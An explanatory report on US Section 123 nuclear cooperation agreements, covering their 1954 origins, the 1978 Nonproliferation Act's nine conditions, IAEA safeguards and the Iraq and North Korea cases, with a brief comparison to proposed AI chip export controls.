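# Section 123 nuclear cooperation agreements and proposals for an equivalent for AI chip exports

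## What a Section 123 agreement is and where its conditions came from

A Section 123 agreement, or 123 agreement, is a pact on peaceful nuclear cooperation between the United States and a foreign partner, named after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. American firms and agencies may not send a reactor, its critical parts or its fuel to a country until such an agreement is in force. The partner normally accepts nine conditions meant to keep the exports out of weapons programs. The State Department negotiates the text, the President approves it, and Congress then has 90 days to object. Some analysts have proposed an arrangement modeled on these agreements for the advanced chips that train and run AI systems.

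### Why civil nuclear trade can feed a weapons program

Power reactors and bombs use the same materials. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, today mostly in centrifuges that spin uranium gas. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapons designers want about 90 percent. Enriching uranium to reactor grade takes well over half the work of reaching weapons grade, and the same machines can do the rest.

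Reactors also make bomb material as they run, because some of the uranium-238 in the core absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The plutonium stays inside the spent fuel, which is far too radioactive to handle. Reprocessing dissolves that fuel and chemically separates the plutonium and leftover uranium. Several countries have done this to make new reactor fuel, but about eight kilograms of separated plutonium is enough to worry inspectors about a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* describes both enrichment and reprocessing as proliferation risks because a country can acquire them for energy and later use them for weapons. The lawyer David Koplow, in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (1978)*, calls such fuels, facilities and components "dual capable".

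*Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, the Congressional Research Service's primer (Kerr and Nikitin 2026), gives the legal term for the sensitive materials as "special nuclear material", meaning plutonium, or uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235. Natural uranium and thorium are "source material", which is less tightly controlled. Fresh power-reactor fuel therefore counts as special nuclear material, though it would need further enrichment to be used in a bomb.

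The American rules build on an international agency and a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, keeps accounts of nuclear material in member countries and sends inspectors to check them. These checks are called safeguards. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or Nonproliferation Treaty, has been in force since 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as the five that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons and putting all its peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. In return, the treaty supports its access to civil nuclear technology. Because the definition depends on the 1967 date rather than on who has nuclear weapons today, India, which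 tested in 1974 and never joined the treaty, cannot be a nuclear-weapon state in the treaty's sense. American export law uses the term in the same way.

### What an agreement permits, and what needs none

A 123 agreement sets the terms for trade and makes licensing possible, but it does not oblige anyone to buy or sell. Morocco and Indonesia have each had an agreement in force since 1981, and neither has a nuclear power plant. An exporter still has to apply for a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that licenses civil nuclear activity, and the NRC can refuse.

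Under an ordinary agreement, American consent rights cover only American material and equipment, and what the partner makes with them. The Arms Control Association points out that a partner can still get enrichment or reprocessing technology elsewhere and use it on uranium from other suppliers, subject to IAEA safeguards. Only a few partners have promised to forgo both enrichment and reprocessing, a commitment known as the gold standard.

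A fair amount of nuclear trade needs no agreement. Kerr and Nikitin describe several channels:

- The Secretary of Energy can authorize the transfer of unclassified nuclear technology and services, such as reactor designs, operator training and know-how for making fuel. These are Part 810 authorizations, after the regulation that governs them. The State Department must concur.
- The NRC can license certain reactor components if the buyer accepts IAEA safeguards on them, promises not to use them for a nuclear explosive and agrees not to pass them on without American consent.
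- The Commerce Department controls dual-use goods, meaning items with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, under its own export rules.
- Nuclear information may go abroad unless it is "restricted data", the statutory term for protected information on weapons design and on the production or energy use of special nuclear material.

An American company could thus get the Energy Secretary's permission to sell a reactor design to a country and train its engineers, yet be unable to ship the reactor. However, the Secretary considers whether the country has a 123 agreement as one factor in the decision, and the list of destinations that get the easiest treatment under Part 810 is based mainly on the agreements in force.

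There are 26 Section 123 agreements in force. The Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* lists 50 countries as partners, along with the IAEA and Taiwan. There are more countries than agreements because one agreement, with the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), covers all 27 members of the European Union. Russia and China both have agreements. The newest, with Thailand, took effect in July 2025. The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 27th in July 2026. According to the Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), it should come into force later in December, although the incoming Congress could make it hard to carry out.

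### Atoms for Peace and the 1954 Act

The U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept nuclear technology secret and under government control, cutting off even Britain and Canada, which had worked on the wartime bomb. President Eisenhower reversed this policy in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 wrote the change into law. The new act let private firms own and export reactors, and it let the government share materials and know-how with other countries under agreements for cooperation.

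The original Section 123 was short. An agreement had to state the scope and duration of the cooperation and contain the partner's guarantees that it would maintain security safeguards, would not use the transferred material for atomic weapons or any other military purpose, and would not pass it to unauthorized persons or third countries. The President had to find that the agreement posed no unreasonable risk to American security. The agreement then lay before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for 30 days. The section did not give the United States a veto over reprocessing, state a penalty for a breach, or require inspections by the IAEA, which did not yet exist.

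Lovering (2026), in *A Short Half-Life for the "Gold Standard"*, calls the exchange behind Atoms for Peace an "elementary bargain" in which countries got access to superior American technology in return for strict security standards and international safeguards. By her count, the United States later exported more than 60 commercial reactors to 17 countries, more than any other supplier. She judges that the bargain worked, and for most customers it did, but it failed with India over a research reactor that Canada had built.

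### India's test of 1974

According to the Nuclear Museum's history of the Indian program, Canada agreed in 1955 to provide India with a reactor based on one of its own at Chalk River, Ontario, and the United States agreed to supply the heavy water. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, so its owner needs no enrichment plant. The reactor, called CIRUS, started up in July 1960 at Trombay, near Bombay.

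Neither supplier had placed strict conditions on India. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes the safeguards in the Canadian agreement as minimal, with wide scope for India to turn the spent fuel into plutonium for explosives. India had insisted on freedom to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, and it believed explosions could be peaceful. That view was less unusual then, when the United States and the Soviet Union both had programs to dig canals and reservoirs with nuclear charges. Schneider's *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a declassified State Department cable to Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the ambassador in New Delhi, records the American terms. India had promised in 1956 that the heavy water would support atomic research and other work with "peaceful purposes". In 1970 Washington reminded India in writing that it would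 not count nuclear explosives made with CIRUS plutonium as peaceful, whatever their intended use. The reminder stated the American interpretation of the 1956 promise without changing its terms, and India did not feel bound by that interpretation.

On May 18, 1974, India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The CIRUS reactor had produced most of its plutonium. According to a 1986 article in Foreign Policy, India was the only country that had exploded a bomb made from materials imported for peaceful purposes, and it insisted on calling the bomb a peaceful device because it had promised peaceful use.

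Much of the law Congress wrote four years later seems intended to fix the problems this case exposed. The promise had covered "peaceful purposes", so the new law prohibited "any nuclear explosive device", whatever its purpose. The United States had supplied heavy water, which never went into the bomb, so the new law also covered plutonium that a buyer produced using American supplies. Congress also required the partner to give the United States a right to demand its exports back after a nuclear test.

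How directly the test led to the law is less clear. According to *CIRUS Reactors Role in a U.S. India Nuclear Agreement*, a polemic against the later US–India nuclear deal, the government first covered up the American heavy water, Congress reacted angrily when this came out, and the 1978 Act resulted. That account leaves out other proliferation concerns of the period. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil a complete set of fuel-cycle plants, including enrichment and reprocessing, and France was negotiating reprocessing plants with South Korea and Pakistan. In the Act, Congress cited only "recent events" and named no country.

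### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978

Drafting the law took several years and spanned two administrations. A letter from the Senate Government Operations Committee, in the files of the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library (1976), reported that extensive negotiations with the Ford administration had produced a compromise on an earlier bill, but that bill did not become law. The House approved its successor 411 to 0 in September 1977 (Voteview, *Key Vote 95th Congress > House > Vote 560*), and the Senate passed its own version 88 to 3 the following February (Voteview, *Key Vote 95th Congress > Senate > Vote 666*). President Carter signed the legislation on March 10, 1978.

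The best-known change in the U.S. Congress's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* was a rewritten Section 123, which replaced the handful of 1954 guarantees with nine conditions. The most demanding requires non-nuclear-weapon states to keep IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, including plants with no U.S. involvement. Other conditions give the United States a say over reprocessing, enrichment and retransfer, and keep safeguards on American exports even after the agreement ends. The President may exempt a partner from any condition if requiring it would seriously damage nonproliferation aims or endanger American security. The Act also created the Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, an unclassified analysis of whether an agreement's controls are adequate. Congress assigned it to the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, an independent body that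 the State Department absorbed in 1999.

Licensing rules changed at the same time. The NRC may not license an export of a reactor or nuclear material until the Secretary of State has conveyed the executive branch's judgment that the export will not be "inimical to the common defense and security". The NRC must then find for itself that the export meets criteria that largely repeat the conditions for agreements. If it cannot, it must publish its reasons and send the application to the President, who may overrule it by executive order. Congress then has 60 days to block the export.

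For existing customers, the sharpest provision was Section 128. It made safeguards on everything a condition of each export to a non-nuclear-weapon state, starting with applications filed 18 months after the Act became law. A country could hold a valid agreement from the 1960s that contained no such term and still lose its supply. Congress separately told the President to renegotiate the older agreements, but the licensing rule did not wait for the talks to succeed. (Here too the President could grant exceptions, subject to review.)

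The Act also listed the conduct that ends trade. The United States must stop exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state that explodes a nuclear device, abandons IAEA safeguards or materially violates them. It must also stop exports to any country that materially violates its agreement with the United States, helps a non-nuclear-weapon state develop a bomb, or agrees to sell such a state reprocessing technology outside an international arrangement that the United States supports. These rules apply only to conduct after March 10, 1978, so India's earlier test did not itself trigger the cutoff. The President may let exports continue if he decides that stopping them would do more harm to nonproliferation or to American security.

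Some decisions arise only after an agreement has taken effect, such as whether a partner may reprocess fuel that came from the United States. The Act calls these "subsequent arrangements", and the Secretary of Energy decides them with the Secretary of State's concurrence. For reprocessing at plants that were new in 1978, both secretaries must judge that approval will not significantly raise the risk of proliferation. They must give the most weight to whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the country could turn the material into a bomb.

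Congress kept a check for itself at nearly every stage. Under the Act's original text, the two houses could block an agreement, or one of the President's waivers, by passing a concurrent resolution within 60 days in session. Such a resolution does not go to the President, so simple majorities would have been enough. A committee that had not acted on a resolution would lose control of it after 45 days, and floor debate could last no more than ten hours. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not overturn executive decisions by votes that bypass the President. Congress later rewrote the procedure for 123 agreements around a joint resolution, which the President can veto, and added a 30-day consultation period that brings the total to 90 days.

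### What the drafters and their critics argued

The Act's supporters presented it as compatible with continued nuclear trade. Carter (1978), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 Statement on Signing H.R. 8638 Into Law*, credited Senators Ribicoff, Glenn and Percy and Representatives Zablocki, Bingham and Findley. He described a middle course between giving up nuclear power and committing to plutonium as a commercial fuel before its risks could be handled safely, and he expected clear criteria to make licensing more predictable. In the Act's first title, which comes before any restrictions, Congress ordered more enrichment capacity at home and told the President to seek an international nuclear fuel authority, with an interim stockpile of reactor-grade uranium for countries that followed strict nonproliferation policies. The reasoning was that a buyer sure of its fuel supply has less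 reason to build an enrichment plant.

That half of the plan largely failed. No international fuel authority was created, while the restrictions took effect on schedule. In 1978 Congress had also wanted to reserve the fuel guarantees for countries that promised not to build new enrichment or reprocessing plants, but it did not make that promise one of the nine conditions. Thirty years later, nonproliferation advocates began pressing for the promise in every agreement, though Congress had attached it only to the fuel guarantees, which never materialized.

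Carter was one of the critics. He signed despite his reservations about the concurrent resolutions, and said he was not conceding that Congress could overturn executive actions "through procedures not provided in the Constitution". The Supreme Court agreed with him five years later in *Chadha*. Critics in the Senate complained about red tape. Pete Domenici of New Mexico offered an amendment to let the NRC waive its full review of export licenses so that each came up only once every five years. Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 665* shows that senators set it aside, 56 to 36, on a motion by Glenn. That vote is a better guide to the opposition than the 88 to 3 vote on final passage, because over a third of those voting were willing to loosen the licensing rules, though hardly any would vote against a nonproliferation bill.

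Foreign governments had the most to lose. Western Europe and Japan planned to reprocess their spent fuel and run breeder reactors on the plutonium, and many of these countries had bought American reactors or fuel under less strict terms. According to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*, an American University thesis that draws on extensive interviews, the Act caused controversy around the world because the United States had acted alone and because Congress had treated commercial reprocessing, plutonium and breeder reactors as inherently dangerous. Carter acknowledged that the law "may involve adjustments by our friends abroad" and predicted that they would come to accept it.

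The practical objection was that a supplier acting alone loses customers without stopping proliferation. The drafters had anticipated this, since the Act directs the President to seek agreement from all nations on the same export rules. Other suppliers followed slowly. The common guidelines they published in 1978 required safeguards only on the goods supplied, and the suppliers as a group did not require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities until 1992. For those 14 years, the United States held its customers to a standard that some of its competitors did not apply. It was able to do this because it began with a commanding share of the market.

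### Why analysts compare AI chips with nuclear exports

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once, which make up most of the work of training or running an AI model. Nvidia's graphics processors are the best-known example. A large AI data center links tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips to work as one machine, and the biggest draw about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Analysts who compare the chip and nuclear trades start with dual use, because the same data center can serve hospitals and banks or help with cyberattacks and weapons design. They add that very few companies can make the best chips, that American export law applies to those companies, and that a buyer who has built a national industry on the chips will need more of them. The chips are also physical objects that an inspector can count.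 The comparison is weakest for what the machines produce, because a trained model is a file that anyone holding it can copy. A customer abroad can also rent a data center over the internet without touching a chip, and nobody has found a computing-power threshold that identifies dangerous uses as clearly as 90 percent enrichment identifies weapons-grade uranium.

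## The nine conditions every agreement must meet

The nine conditions make up a single sentence in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, which contains the Atomic Energy Act. Negotiators can adjust much of an agreement, including its duration and the kinds of cooperation it covers, but the text must include every condition that applies to the partner unless the President grants an exemption.

The conditions cover several categories of American supply, but few conditions cover every category. Nuclear material means fuel and its ingredients. A utilization facility is, in practice, a reactor. A production facility is a plant that makes or separates special nuclear material, such as an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Sensitive nuclear technology is unpublished information that is important for building or running an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water plant. Most conditions also cover special nuclear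 material that the partner produces with American supplies, such as the plutonium that forms inside an American-supplied reactor.

In the statute's order, the conditions are:

| Condition | What it covers | Applies to nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safeguards on American supplies | Supplied material and equipment, and special nuclear material used in them or made with them | Yes |
| 2. Comprehensive safeguards | All nuclear material in the partner's peaceful activities, whatever its origin | No |
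| 3. No explosive or military use | Supplied material, equipment and sensitive technology, and special nuclear material made with them | Yes |
| 4. American right of return | Supplied material and equipment, and special nuclear material made with them | No |
| 5. No transfer without consent | Supplied material, facilities and restricted data, and special nuclear material made with the material or facilities | Yes |
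| 6. Physical security | Supplied material, and special nuclear material used in or made with supplied material or facilities | Yes |
| 7. Approval to reprocess, enrich or alter | Supplied material, and any material used in or made with supplied material or facilities | Yes |
| 8. Approved storage sites | Plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium above 20 percent, if supplied or recovered from covered material | Yes |
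| 9. Copied technology | Special nuclear material and facilities that the partner makes with supplied sensitive technology | Yes |

The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) reprints a State Department list that orders the conditions differently, so a condition's number can vary between documents.

Congress relaxed most of the conditions for military cooperation with allies, such as the supply of weapon parts or naval reactor technology. Military agreements fall under other sections of the Act, and the relaxed conditions do not apply to the 26 civil trade agreements.

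### Safeguards, peaceful use and the right of return

Condition 1 keeps American supplies under safeguards for as long as the partner holds them, "irrespective of the duration of other provisions in the agreement", even if one side ends the agreement early. A reactor may run for 60 years and most agreements last 30, so without this wording a partner could wait for the agreement to expire and then run an American reactor with no inspections. Condition 1 is the only condition with an explicit duration. Congress did not specify how long conditions 3 to 9 last, but American negotiators normally include a clause that keeps the main controls in force after the agreement lapses.

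Condition 2 requires a non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear work, including work it controls outside its territory. Congress made this a condition of "continued United States nuclear supply", so the requirement lasts only as long as the trade does. If the partner expels the inspectors, American exports stop. Condition 1 still requires the partner to keep safeguards on what it has already received, though a government that has expelled inspectors might ignore that duty too.

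Condition 2 covers only "peaceful" nuclear activities, which leaves a gap. The Nonproliferation Treaty bans nuclear weapons but allows other military uses, such as submarine reactors, and a member may arrange with the IAEA to take material out of safeguards for such uses. Condition 3 closes the gap for American supplies. The partner guarantees that it will not use them, or special nuclear material made with them, for a nuclear explosive, for research on one, or for "any other military purpose", such as fueling a submarine.

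Condition 3 also applies to China, Russia and the United Kingdom. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet on Section 123 describes nuclear-weapon states as exempt, but the statute's only exception is for military agreements with allies. China can have its own weapons program, but it cannot use American fuel or reactors in it.

Under condition 4, the United States may demand the return of its material and equipment, along with any special nuclear material the partner has made with them, if the partner explodes a nuclear device or terminates or abrogates a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. An explosion triggers this right even if the material in the device had no connection with the United States. A material violation of safeguards ends American exports but does not by itself trigger the right.

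An agreement can set stricter conditions than the statute requires. According to Kerr and Nikitin, the agreement with the United Arab Emirates lets the United States demand its supplies back if the Emirates acquire an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The statute does not require a partner to return sensitive technology, presumably because engineers cannot give back what they have learned.

### Consent over movement, processing and storage

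Condition 5 bars the partner from passing American supplies to unauthorized persons, or letting those supplies leave its jurisdiction, without American consent. It covers exports and also transfers within the partner's borders, such as a state utility giving fuel to a private company not authorized to hold it.

Condition 6 is the vaguest of the nine. The partner must maintain "adequate physical security", but the statute does not define "adequate", so the agreements and the regulations supply the detail. The condition covers nuclear material but not equipment, so a reactor with no fuel in it falls outside the guarantee.

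Condition 7 has caused much of the argument between the United States and its partners. The partner may not reprocess or enrich American material, or material that it has used in an American reactor, without prior approval. Congress wrote "material" rather than "special nuclear material", so a partner that buys natural uranium from the United States needs approval to enrich it. The partner also needs approval to alter "in form or content" any plutonium, uranium-233, uranium enriched above 20 percent, or material that has been in a reactor. For example, it needs approval to cut open a spent fuel rod for examination, but not to press fresh low-enriched uranium into fuel pellets.

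Condition 8 covers the materials most easily used in a bomb. It requires the partner to store plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched above 20 percent only at sites that the United States has approved in advance. Twenty percent is the usual boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, and a practical bomb needs the highly enriched kind. The condition covers plutonium "recovered" from fuel, so it starts to apply once a reprocessing plant has separated the plutonium.

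Condition 9 covers copies of U.S.-supplied technology. If the United States supplies the design for a centrifuge plant and the partner's engineers later build another plant from the same drawings, the new plant must meet all the same requirements as the original, even if every part is local. The condition has had little to apply to so far because the United States has never provided enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state, according to the Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). If it ever does, this condition will be harder to enforce than the others, because inspectors can weigh uranium and count fuel rods but have no comparable way to tell where an engineer learned to build a centrifuge.

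### How obligations follow material through the fuel cycle

Officials call material that carries these duties "US-obligated". Uranium can become so by coming from the United States or by passing through an American-supplied reactor, and plutonium becomes so if it is made using American fuel or an American reactor.

One batch of nuclear material can carry obligations to several countries. If Australia mines uranium, the United States enriches it and Japan uses it in a reactor, Japan has obligations to both suppliers and needs consent from both before it reprocesses the spent fuel. When a plant mixes obligated and unobligated uranium, nobody can separate them again, so accountants assign each supplier a proportional share of the output.

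Suppose that a non-nuclear-weapon state buys a one-gigawatt reactor from an American company, along with American fuel.

1. **Delivery.** Condition 2 comes first, because the buyer must already have IAEA safeguards on all its other peaceful nuclear activities. Once the reactor and fuel arrive, condition 1 puts them under safeguards and condition 3 limits them to peaceful use. The buyer must guard the fuel under condition 6, and condition 7 stops it from enriching the fuel further without approval.
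2. **Operation.** Each year the reactor discharges about 20 tons of spent fuel containing roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium, about 25 times the eight kilograms that would worry inspectors. Nobody exported this plutonium, but the buyer made it with American fuel in an American reactor, so conditions 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 cover it. Either connection would be enough. If the buyer switches to Russian fuel, the plutonium is still US-obligated because of the reactor, and American fuel has the same effect in a Russian reactor.
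3. **Storage.** The operator moves the spent fuel to a cooling pool and later to dry casks. Conditions 1 and 6 require safeguards and guards. Condition 8 does not yet apply, since the plutonium is still mixed into the fuel, and the buyer needs no American approval for the storage site.
4. **Shipment to a third country.** The buyer needs consent under condition 5 to send the spent fuel abroad, and approval under condition 7 if the foreign plant will reprocess it. Japan made such a request in 1978, when it wanted to send spent fuel to the United Kingdom for reprocessing. Kerr and Nikitin identify this as the first subsequent arrangement that the United States approved under the new law.
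5. **Reprocessing.** If the buyer has its own reprocessing plant, condition 5 does not come up, but condition 7 still does. After the plant has separated the plutonium, condition 8 limits where the buyer may store it. Turning the plutonium into new reactor fuel alters its form, so that step needs approval under condition 7 as well.
6. **After the agreement ends.** Condition 1 keeps safeguards on the reactor, the remaining fuel and the plutonium for as long as the country holds them.

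The same country could build an enrichment plant with its own technology and feed it uranium from Kazakhstan. The United States would have no consent rights over the enriched uranium, though condition 2 would still require IAEA inspection of the plant. If the operator then loaded that uranium into the American reactor as fuel, it would become US-obligated, and the country would need American approval to reprocess it.

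### When approval comes years in advance

Condition 7 requires prior approval, but Congress did not require a separate decision on each request. Japan asked case by case for ten years after 1978. Its new agreement in 1988 came with 30 years of advance consent for sending spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing, and the Department of Energy gave consent for the same period for shipping the separated plutonium home by sea. A country that invests in reprocessing has good reason to want advance consent, because a new administration in Washington could otherwise refuse permission after the plants are running. However, advance consent means the United States can no longer weigh each request against current circumstances.

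In February 1988, GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress, concluded that the proposed agreement with Japan did not meet condition 5 on transfers or condition 7 on reprocessing (GAO 1988). Under the statute, the President submits an agreement as meeting the nine conditions and Congress decides whether to object. Congress did not block this one, and it took effect in July. Its initial 30 years ended in 2018, but it stays in force until one side terminates it.

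Euratom and India also have broad consent to reprocess. India's consent required it to first build a new national reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards. An arrangement signed in 2010 covers two such plants, and any further plant would need a new arrangement.

Other agreements put off the decision and set out how the two governments will reach it. The agreement with South Korea, in force since 2015, lets a high-level joint commission approve enrichment below 20 percent. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), the United States opposed using that option until November 2025, and the two governments are now negotiating the scope of a program that would not include American technology.

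The Saudi agreement follows a similar pattern, but the technology could be American. Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement only if both governments agree in writing after a two-year joint study. A plant using American technology could enrich to 5 percent, or up to 20 percent after another study. On paper this satisfies condition 7, because enrichment requires American approval. For enriched uranium, condition 8 requires American approval of the storage site only above 20 percent. Saudi Arabia could therefore store uranium enriched to exactly 20 percent without that approval, although the plant would already have done most of the work of reaching weapons grade. Zengerle (2026), in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, reported on December 1 that the agreement's opponents expected a Senate vote within days.

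### The President's power to exempt an agreement

The President may leave any of the nine conditions out of a civil agreement only if he determines that including it would be "seriously prejudicial" to American nonproliferation objectives or would otherwise jeopardize "the common defense and security". A President might argue that a partner would refuse the condition and buy its reactors from a supplier with weaker safeguards. The President must separately determine in writing that every civil agreement, exempt or not, will promote American security and will not pose an unreasonable risk to it.

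Since 1985, an agreement that uses the exemption has needed a joint resolution of approval from Congress before it can take effect. Congress can block an ordinary agreement only by passing a resolution that the President can veto. A President who uses the exemption therefore needs a majority in both houses, while one who avoids it needs just over a third of the votes in one house to sustain a veto. This gives an administration a strong reason to find wording that meets all nine conditions, and to argue that debatable wording meets them.

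According to Kerr and Nikitin, every agreement in force is nonexempt. The agreements with China, Russia and the United Kingdom do not need exemptions from conditions 2 and 4 because those conditions apply only to non-nuclear-weapon states. The Trump administration also submitted the Saudi agreement as nonexempt, so Congress does not need to vote to approve it.

India could not meet condition 2 because it had nuclear weapons and kept some facilities outside safeguards. The Hyde Act of 2006 let the President waive that condition and several other provisions for India alone, and Congress approved the resulting agreement in a separate law in October 2008. The agreement is nonexempt only in a technical sense, because the waiver came from the Hyde Act rather than from the President's general power under Section 123.

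### What the conditions leave out

The Act does not require a partner to adopt the Additional Protocol, which helps the IAEA look for undeclared nuclear activity. Congress wrote the nine conditions in 1978, and the IAEA finalized the protocol in 1997, after Iraq's secret weapons program showed how much comprehensive safeguards could miss. Among the countries with agreements in force, only Argentina and Brazil have not adopted it.

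The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 delays agreements with partners that have no Additional Protocol, but does not forbid them. The President must first explain in a report how the agreement would serve American security without contributing to proliferation, then wait 90 days before sending Congress the proliferation assessment. The rule exempts governments that already had an agreement in June 2019, so it would not apply to renewals with Argentina or Brazil. The Trump administration sent its report on Saudi Arabia in November 2025.

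The Act also does not require a ban on enrichment or reprocessing, since condition 7 covers only US-obligated material. The National Academies connect such a ban, known as the "gold standard", with condition 9, which the State Department lists last as "Additional Restrictions". But that condition covers only what a partner makes with American sensitive technology. The United Arab Emirates went much further and gave up enrichment and reprocessing altogether. Taiwan has also made a binding commitment to do so, while Mexico and Vietnam have made political commitments to buy their fuel on the international market.

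The conditions also do not cover whether a partner might want a bomb. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would develop one as soon as possible if Iran did. The proliferation assessment for the Saudi agreement mentions such statements and still finds that the text meets all nine conditions. The Arms Control Association objects that the assessment does not adequately address the threat. A government can sign all nine guarantees whatever it plans to do later, so that objection applies to the President's separate finding about security risk.

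## IAEA inspections, the Additional Protocol and the Saudi substitute

American officials seldom inspect a partner's reactors themselves. They rely on the IAEA, which inspects under its own agreement with each country. For non-nuclear-weapon states in the Nonproliferation Treaty, the agency bases these agreements on INFCIRC/153, a model text from the early 1970s. A country that brings such an agreement into force accepts comprehensive safeguards, as condition 2 requires.

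### From a country's accounts to a finding

The government first sets up a national system to track its nuclear material and sends the IAEA an opening inventory, along with design details for each plant. Under Article 7 of its agreement with the IAEA, Saudi Arabia must keep such a system, and the agency must check the results with independent measurements.

Plant operators then report what enters and leaves, and about once a year they stop to take stock. The opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, should equal the amount they find. The IAEA calls any gap "material unaccounted for". A power reactor should show no gap, because its fuel comes in whole assemblies that people can count. A plant that handles uranium gas or dissolved plutonium nearly always shows one, because instruments have errors and residue clings to pipes.

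Inspectors check these records by counting items, measuring radiation and sending samples to a laboratory outside Vienna. Between visits they rely on seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container, and on cameras, which might record a crane lifting a cask out of a spent fuel pool. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the agency's 2025 totals were nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, more than 24,000 seals checked and nearly 1,400 cameras. Routine inspections cover agreed points inside declared plants. The country normally gets a week's notice, or 24 hours for plants that hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent.

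Each year the agency draws a conclusion about each country. If inspectors find a discrepancy, they ask for an explanation, and if the answer does not satisfy them, the Director General takes the matter to the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors. The IAEA cannot punish a country, but the Board can report it to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in September, according to Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

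### How much material matters, and how soon

Inspectors cannot track every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA sets its targets around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. Critics have long called these figures too high, since the Nagasaki bomb used only about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

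The agency also sets timeliness goals for detecting the loss of a significant quantity. The traditional goals are one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for material still inside spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched and natural uranium. They roughly follow the time a country would need to turn each material into bomb parts. But the IAEA estimates that a country that already has plutonium metal would need only 7 to 10 days, much less than the one-month goal.

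A one-gigawatt reactor produces about three gigawatts of heat. Running 90 percent of the time, it releases about 990 gigawatt-days of heat a year. Modern fuel yields about 50 gigawatt-days per ton, so the reactor discharges about 20 tons of spent fuel a year. Roughly 1 percent of that is plutonium, about 200 kilograms or 25 significant quantities. The leftover uranium-235, perhaps 160 kilograms, adds about two more. Saudi Arabia plans two reactors of 1.4 gigawatts each, according to the Arms Control Association. By the same arithmetic, they would discharge about 70 significant quantities of plutonium a year.

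Spent fuel is among the easier materials to safeguard. The 200 kilograms of plutonium are contained in about 40 assemblies, each of which has its own serial number, weighs more than half a ton and gives off lethal radiation. A thief would need two assemblies to get enough plutonium for a bomb, and a reprocessing plant to extract it. Reprocessing plants are much harder to safeguard. A plant that handles 800 tons of spent fuel a year separates about eight tons of plutonium, so a measurement error of 1 percent would amount to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone cannot rule out a loss at such a plant, so the IAEA adds continuous monitoring and more inspectors.

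### What inspectors missed in Iraq and North Korea

Iraq was under comprehensive safeguards from the 1970s, and inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear center, near Baghdad. They checked the declared research reactors and their fuel and correctly found nothing missing. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors to whom the Security Council had given much wider powers learned that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium with electromagnetic separators. Some of that work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter, and Iraq had built a larger plant at Tarmiya.

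In 1992 North Korea falsely told the IAEA that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant, and laboratory analysis of the dust pointed to several rounds of separation over different years. The agency then asked to see two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from the separation, using a clause in INFCIRC/153 that allows "special inspections" beyond the usual places. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nonproliferation Treaty. The IAEA Board reported the country to the Security Council, but inspectors never got into the two sites.

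The Iraqi case showed how little inspectors could see, while the North Korean case showed that they could catch a government lying and still be refused access. North Korea expelled its last inspectors in 2009, and the IAEA now monitors it mostly by satellite, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. The agency has not used special inspections against another unwilling government since 1993, so this legal power gives little assurance in practice.

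### What the Additional Protocol added

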